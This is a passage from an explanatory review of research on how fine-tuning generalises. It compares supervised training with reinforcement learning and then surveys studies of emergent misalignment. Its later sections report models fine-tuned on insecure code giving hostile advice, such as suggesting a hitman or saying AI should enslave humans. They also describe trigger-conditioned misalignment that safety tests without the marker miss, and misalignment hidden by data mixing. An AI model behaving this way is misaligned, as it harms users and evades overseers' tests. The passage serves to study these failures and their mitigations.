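| Answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

With varied prompts, the model learned to use the stated card values, but its score on the original experiment's rule change rose only to 6%. That change also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training hands did not contain. Worked reasoning raised the score to 86% even when the prompt never varied. In Sokoban, varied prompts helped more than worked reasoning. When numbers replaced the names of the moves, varied prompts raised the Llama model's score from 0% to 91%, while worked reasoning alone raised it to 43%.

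These results show that models can learn to handle a changed rule through ordinary supervised training, but the worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They kept only its correct solutions. The comparison may also favour supervised training in Sokoban, where the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles. The researchers also chose each method's best saved model by its average score on the tests themselves, which somewhat inflates all the results.

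### April 2026: training length, data and model strength

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger shift than a change in the value of a king. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, they asked whether training on mathematics improves a model's performance in other subjects. They fine-tuned several models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by another model and checked by a program.

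After one pass through the data, the main model, Qwen3-14B, was much better at mathematics but had improved little elsewhere, and some of its scores had fallen. This matched earlier reports that supervised training does not generalise. But when training continued for eight passes, the scores in other subjects recovered and most rose above their starting level. The model's responses became very long early in training, when its scores were weakest, and grew shorter as the scores recovered. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers trained for 16 passes without reducing the step size.

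With the same number of weight updates and examples per update, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave a science score of 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. A larger dataset can therefore look less useful than a smaller one only because the model was trained on it for too few passes.

The kind of solution also had a large effect on Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
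|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Long worked reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions, final steps only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The arithmetic game Countdown resembles GeneralPoints. Its solutions contain almost no mathematical knowledge, but they show how to try an approach, check it and go back when it fails. Qwen3-14B seems to have applied these methods to programming and science. Weaker models benefited less. InternLM2.5-20B, which has more weights than Qwen3-14B but began with lower scores, gained less than a point in mathematics from Countdown. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse even when trained on the mathematics solutions, and its responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues think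 weak models copy the length of the reasoning without learning what makes it work.

Models trained on the long solutions also complied with harmful requests more often. Supervised training did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests in a direct comparison. Ren and colleagues do not conclude that supervised training is generally better, because they matched the number of updates but not the total computation.

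### November 2026: matching the amount of data

Comparisons of the two methods often give them very different amounts of training material. A model trained with reinforcement learning may attempt each problem eight times, while a supervised model typically sees one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined whether this explained the gap between their results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other question sets, on subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics.

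Reinforcement learning raised the average score in mathematics from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. The researchers then trained the original model on solutions written by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and by the Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Source of the solutions | Number of solutions | Average on the other tests |
|---|---|---|
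| Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | About 15,000 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

With about 15,000 solutions, supervised training performed worse than reinforcement learning, even with the best mixture. With about 138,000 solutions, equal to the number of attempts in reinforcement learning, it performed as well as reinforcement learning, and slightly better with a suitable mixture.

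To reach 138,000 solutions, Hou and colleagues included about 98,600 with wrong final answers. These did less harm than one might expect because most of their steps were sound. One language model judged the reasoning wholly or mostly correct in 91% of a sample, and another in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with correct ones did not improve the average, which was then 43.4. Training on the roughly 39,600 correct solutions alone gave an average only slightly below that of reinforcement learning.

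Training repeatedly on a smaller set of solutions did not work as well as training once on all 138,000, even with about the same computation. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps. One possible reason is that their solutions came from a much stronger model and were harder to imitate, so a single pass was not enough. Most of the solutions in the later experiment came from a model closely related to the one being trained.

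The evidence that supervised training can match reinforcement learning is stronger than the evidence that it can outperform it. The lead of 0.6 points is about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and the researchers trained each model only once. With a different starting model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

The source of the solutions mattered at least as much as their number. Training on 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B alone raised the model's average by only 2.9 points. Nine tenths of the best mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that supervised training can pass on most of what reinforcement learning has achieved, but not that it could have achieved the same without reinforcement learning.

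Three of the twelve tests account for about four fifths of the average gain from reinforcement learning. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score from 9.2% to 45.7%, while the model trained on 15,607 solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. The questions have up to ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10%. The lower score suggests that the scoring program often could not find an answer in the response. Part of the measured gap between the two methods may therefore reflect the format of the answers more than the quality of the reasoning.

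### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help partly because they contain more unusual ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, and it identified 138, including completing the square, proof by contradiction and the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common and many were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. A method used in one solution in 1,000 would appear about 15 times among 15,000 solutions and about 138 times among 138,000, so only the larger set would cover it.

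The data from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. The attempts made during reinforcement learning covered 137 methods.

The researchers then trained one model only on solutions that used the most common methods and compared it with a model trained on the usual mixture. On MMLU-Pro, the first model still used rare methods in 455 responses, but only 40 were correct. The second used them in 550 responses, and 108 were correct. Examples of rare methods therefore seem to have improved the model's accuracy with them more than they increased its use of them. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so 108 correct responses can explain only a small part of a large difference in scores. The method labels are also rough, and some, such as "percentages", describe a topic more than a method.

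Hou and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem about a very small transformer. Each question can be solved by K methods, and the training data use one of them much more often than the rest. The test then contains the clue for only one method. When K is large, the results are as follows:

- After supervised training, the model is almost always right if the method made up at least 1/log K of the training solutions to that question.
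- If the method made up at most 1/K of them, the model gives the right answer with a probability of no more than one half.
- After reinforcement learning, the model is almost always right, whichever method the test requires.

The difference arises because the supervised loss gives more weight to common methods, while the reward is the same for every correct method. With 100 methods, the two thresholds would be about 22% and 1%. The methods' shares must add up to 100%, so no more than four could reach 22% for any one question. The theorem therefore explains why rare methods need more examples, but it does not guarantee that supervised training can learn them all. It also assumes that reinforcement learning can calculate the average reward exactly. A real model can earn a reward for a rare method only after discovering it in its own attempts.

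### What the dispute has settled

The original gap is real in the setting where it was found. Lin and colleagues reproduced the collapse on new instructions, and similar failures still occur. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on one task and tested it on a group of related ones. All three training recipes that included supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's overall score, while all three that used only reinforcement learning raised it. The supervised models often produced gibberish on the other tasks because they had overfit to the format of the training responses. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this.

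Reinforcement learning also did better in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a study of legal translation. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning avoids copying common training patterns when familiar parts have to be combined in new ways. But supervised learning did better on one set of tests in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), which tested whether models can call software tools correctly when users write in different languages. The best supervised model got 67.4% of calls entirely right, compared with 55.3% for reinforcement learning and 61.3% for the two combined.

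The size and direction of the gap therefore depend on the data. Supervised training generalises badly when the examples all use one fixed prompt and give answers without reasoning, or when they are too few or of poor quality. It can do as well as reinforcement learning when the prompts vary and there are enough solutions with worked reasoning, provided the model is strong enough and trains for long enough. Nobody has yet shown that it can do so consistently without solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

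### ARC-AGI-3

These experiments used fairly small models. The strongest models of 2026 have made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems in the form of interactive games. The games have no stated rules or goal, so a player has to explore to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the test's designers wanted games that were easy for people and hard for AI, with a score that compares how efficiently people and AI use their actions. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

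ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It needed a specially adapted test setup to reach that score (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

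The software that manages a model's input and memory during a game can greatly affect its score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Because the model was the same, the 37-point difference comes from the software and not from the training method.

The rise since March is harder to explain. Today's leading models learn from huge collections of text, from chosen responses and from their own scored attempts. Developers often change several of these stages between models and disclose little about them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but complains that outsiders know little about how it works. To attribute the rise to one training method, researchers would need two versions of the same model that differ only in that method,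 as Chu and colleagues had. No such pair is public for the Astra models.

The games may also have become less novel to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can overfit models to even carefully built tests by training on data that targets them, as happened with earlier ARC tests. A developer could build similar games and use them for supervised learning, with recordings of successful play as labels, or for reinforcement learning, with the game's score as the reward.

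Some of the progress comes from systems other than the leading companies' models. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. He attributes the competitors' progress to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt a system during testing. Winning entries had to be open source and able to run offline, so researchers can remove one component at a time and measure its effect, which they cannot do with Astra.

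## Language models fine-tuned on insecure code

Most of the models described so far did worse outside their training data or fell back on something familiar. In early 2025, researchers reported that a language model they had fine-tuned to write code with security flaws behaved more strangely, giving hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. The answers were fluent and on topic, so the model still worked, but it had generalised from its examples in a coherent way that nobody intended.

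### Six thousand flawed programs

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. One request asked for a function that copies a file, and the code in the response also gave every user of the computer permission to change the copy. The requests never mentioned security, and the responses contained only code, with no warning about the flaws.

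The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. The researchers then asked it eight unrelated questions. It suggested that a bored user search the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy, recommended a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. A second language model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. They classed 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original model's, and called the effect emergent misalignment.

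Four out of five answers were still normal, even though the researchers had selected the questions because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time, while the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini almost never did. All of these models gave misaligned answers more often when the questions required them to answer in Python code, like the training responses.

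### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained models on other datasets to find out which part of the data mattered.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, code with hidden flaws | Often misaligned |
| The same requests, secure code | Normal |
| Requests for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, the same flawed code | Normal |
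| Harmful requests, compliant answers | No broad misalignment |
| Flawed code only when the request contains a trigger | Misaligned only with the trigger |

The secure-code control shows that the coding topic, the format and the amount of training were not enough to cause the broad hostility. Another control tested whether fine-tuning had merely removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so, but without the same broad hostility. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused them.

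In the third control, the responses were the same flawed programs, but the user had asked for them, for instance to teach a class about security. In the notation used earlier, the labels y were the same and only the inputs x differed. The flawed code is therefore not a sufficient cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the implied intent matters, because giving someone code with a hidden flaw looks malicious, while giving a teacher a requested example is helpful.

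*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for the trigger version, with 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contain a special marker and 6,000 secure programs whose requests do not. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and normal ones otherwise. This rules out general damage to the model, since the same weights can still produce normal answers. A safety test without the marker would not detect the misalignment.

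In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the legitimate-purpose control with GPT-4.1. The model behaved normally on plain questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were worded like the training requests, with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either condition, and GPT-4o trained on the legitimate-purpose data gave them only 0.3% of the time. Stating a purpose therefore greatly reduced the unwanted generalisation but did not always prevent it.

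Other datasets have the same effect, and some contain nothing obviously harmful. Betley and colleagues had a model that was told to be evil generate number sequences, then removed that instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of them. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment by fine-tuning on data that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

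### Why narrow examples can have a broad effect

At least two rules fit the 6,000 programs. A model could hide flaws in code and otherwise behave normally, or it could act in general like someone who wants to harm the user. The training examples contain only code, so they don't determine which rule the model learns. This is another case of underspecification, but here the broader rule is the unwanted one.

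The leading explanation, proposed by OpenAI researchers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because that makes the flawed programs more probable and so lowers the loss. The model then shows the character's other behaviour too.

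A toy calculation illustrates why the stated purpose could matter. Treat the model as a mixture of a helpful character and a malicious one, with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the malicious one. Suppose the helpful character would write a given hidden flaw with probability 0.01 and the malicious one with probability 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by

0.5 / 0.01 = 50

and three examples are enough to raise them to 125 to 1. If a teacher asks for the flaw, both characters might supply it with probability 0.5. The factor is then 1, and even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged.

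Gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule, and the calculation leaves out a third character, helpful except when writing code, who would fit the examples just as well. The explanation therefore also needs a reason why training favours the broad change. *Follow the Gradient* (Soligo and co-workers, 2026) reports one: the broad solution has a lower loss and is more stable than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss.

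### Evidence from internal features and small models

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then strengthened or weakened these features and identified the ten that most affected misalignment.

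The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were related to sarcasm. The researchers searched for features with this effect, so finding some is unsurprising. It is more telling that one feature worked across models trained on different subjects, including bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in that comparison from the aligned ones.

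The misbehavior varied with the training data. Mentions of a desire for control were more common in the output of models trained on insecure code, and harmful advice was more common in that of models trained on bad advice. Wang and colleagues also produced misbehavior with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the model's written reasoning.

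*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner, Soligo and co-workers, found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. The researchers used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In their summary of the work, they report small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. They could even produce the effect with a rank-1 adapter, one of the simplest possible additions to a network. It changes a table of weights W to

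W + b aᵀ

where a and b are single lists of numbers. If such a small change can alter behaviour on so many subjects, it probably draws on something the network already represents.

### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also consider this possibility, and one of their results fits it. When they fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some.

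The loss of safety training cannot fully explain the effect, because it also occurs in models with little safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found it in a Qwen model that had only been trained to predict text. That model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, which makes it harder to distinguish insecure code from a hostile answer.

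*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of an evil character makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. The researchers used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 user prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The relationship is probably weaker for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the network layer with the strongest correlation.

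The researchers also rewrote some datasets in a different format with the same content, such as medical advice turned into code. On average, this roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice had changed in similar internal directions (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

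These results are evidence against a single "evil" direction that explains every case. They are weaker evidence against the idea that training strengthens existing characters, provided there are several and each depends on the context. Dubiński and colleagues favour a version like this, in which a model can learn different characters for different inputs.

### Replications and failures in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it unreliable in other models. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models separately on secure and insecure code and had them complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code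 version of each model scored on a ten-point alignment scale, in two training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

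The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, did not show the effect. Only the top two in the table showed it in both runs. But bad medical advice lowered the scores of all 12 models tested on it. This helps reconcile the study with the results from small models trained on bad advice instead of code. However, medical advice is closer than code is to questions about harm, so the generalisation is less surprising.

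*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models, by Dickson, in which the misalignment rate after fine-tuning was well under 1% but about ten times the rate before.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets in November 2026. Insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions. However, broader tests found changes that those questions had missed. For each kind of bad behaviour, the researchers calculated

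(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. Insecure code gave a score of 0.18 for discrimination. If a model had discriminated in 20% of its answers before, that would mean about 34% afterwards.

The models differed widely. The average score across all datasets and behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The two newest models were the least affected, but this is not yet good evidence that newer models resist the effect. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception, the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual network unchanged, and Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset.

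The November study found no clear link between model size and the strength of the effect, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. The findings are compatible, because that correlation depends on models with over 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the November study had 70 billion.

### Corrective training and diluted data

A little further training seems to reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 unrelated examples of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

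*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also appeared to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad responses had different lengths. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push models back and forth between misaligned and normal behaviour.

Mixing good data with the bad also seems to reduce misalignment in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when 75% of the training programs were insecure, though for health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. But Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing, like corrective training, can hide the problem. They asked the eight questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned.

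| Training | Ordinary questions | With the code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Corrective training worked much better than mixing, but some misalignment remained. A topic can also be the cue. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Afterwards, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

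Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training earlier. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code had caused misalignment, they found an earlier saved version that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Users of GPT-4o cannot access such versions, but training it with much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about early stopping, because their models kept improving at the coding task after misalignment appeared. Early stopping failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared before the models had learned half of the task.

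### Inoculation prompting

In a method they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues leave the bad responses in the training data and add an instruction that accounts for them, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They remove the instruction before using the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In the toy calculation above, the instruction brings the factor of 50 closer to 1. They believe the requests for insecure code for a class worked the same way.

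With insecure code, the "evil assistant" instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers, but the model still learned to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. The instruction's meaning matters, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them did not. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and co-workers, reports a similar result for playful, brief answers. Asking for brevity during training left a model almost as playful as before but not unusually brief.

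Inoculated models can still misbehave when part of the input resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues brought back misaligned answers by telling the model that it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues did the same by telling the model "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. When a question had the same format as those 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most runs when the instruction was later removed. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even when instructed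 "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the model often gave the same answer.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. That training uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, so they tested whether the method is safer when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, repeating the instruction after training made 21.6% of answers to the eight questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, the figure was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions had no effect.
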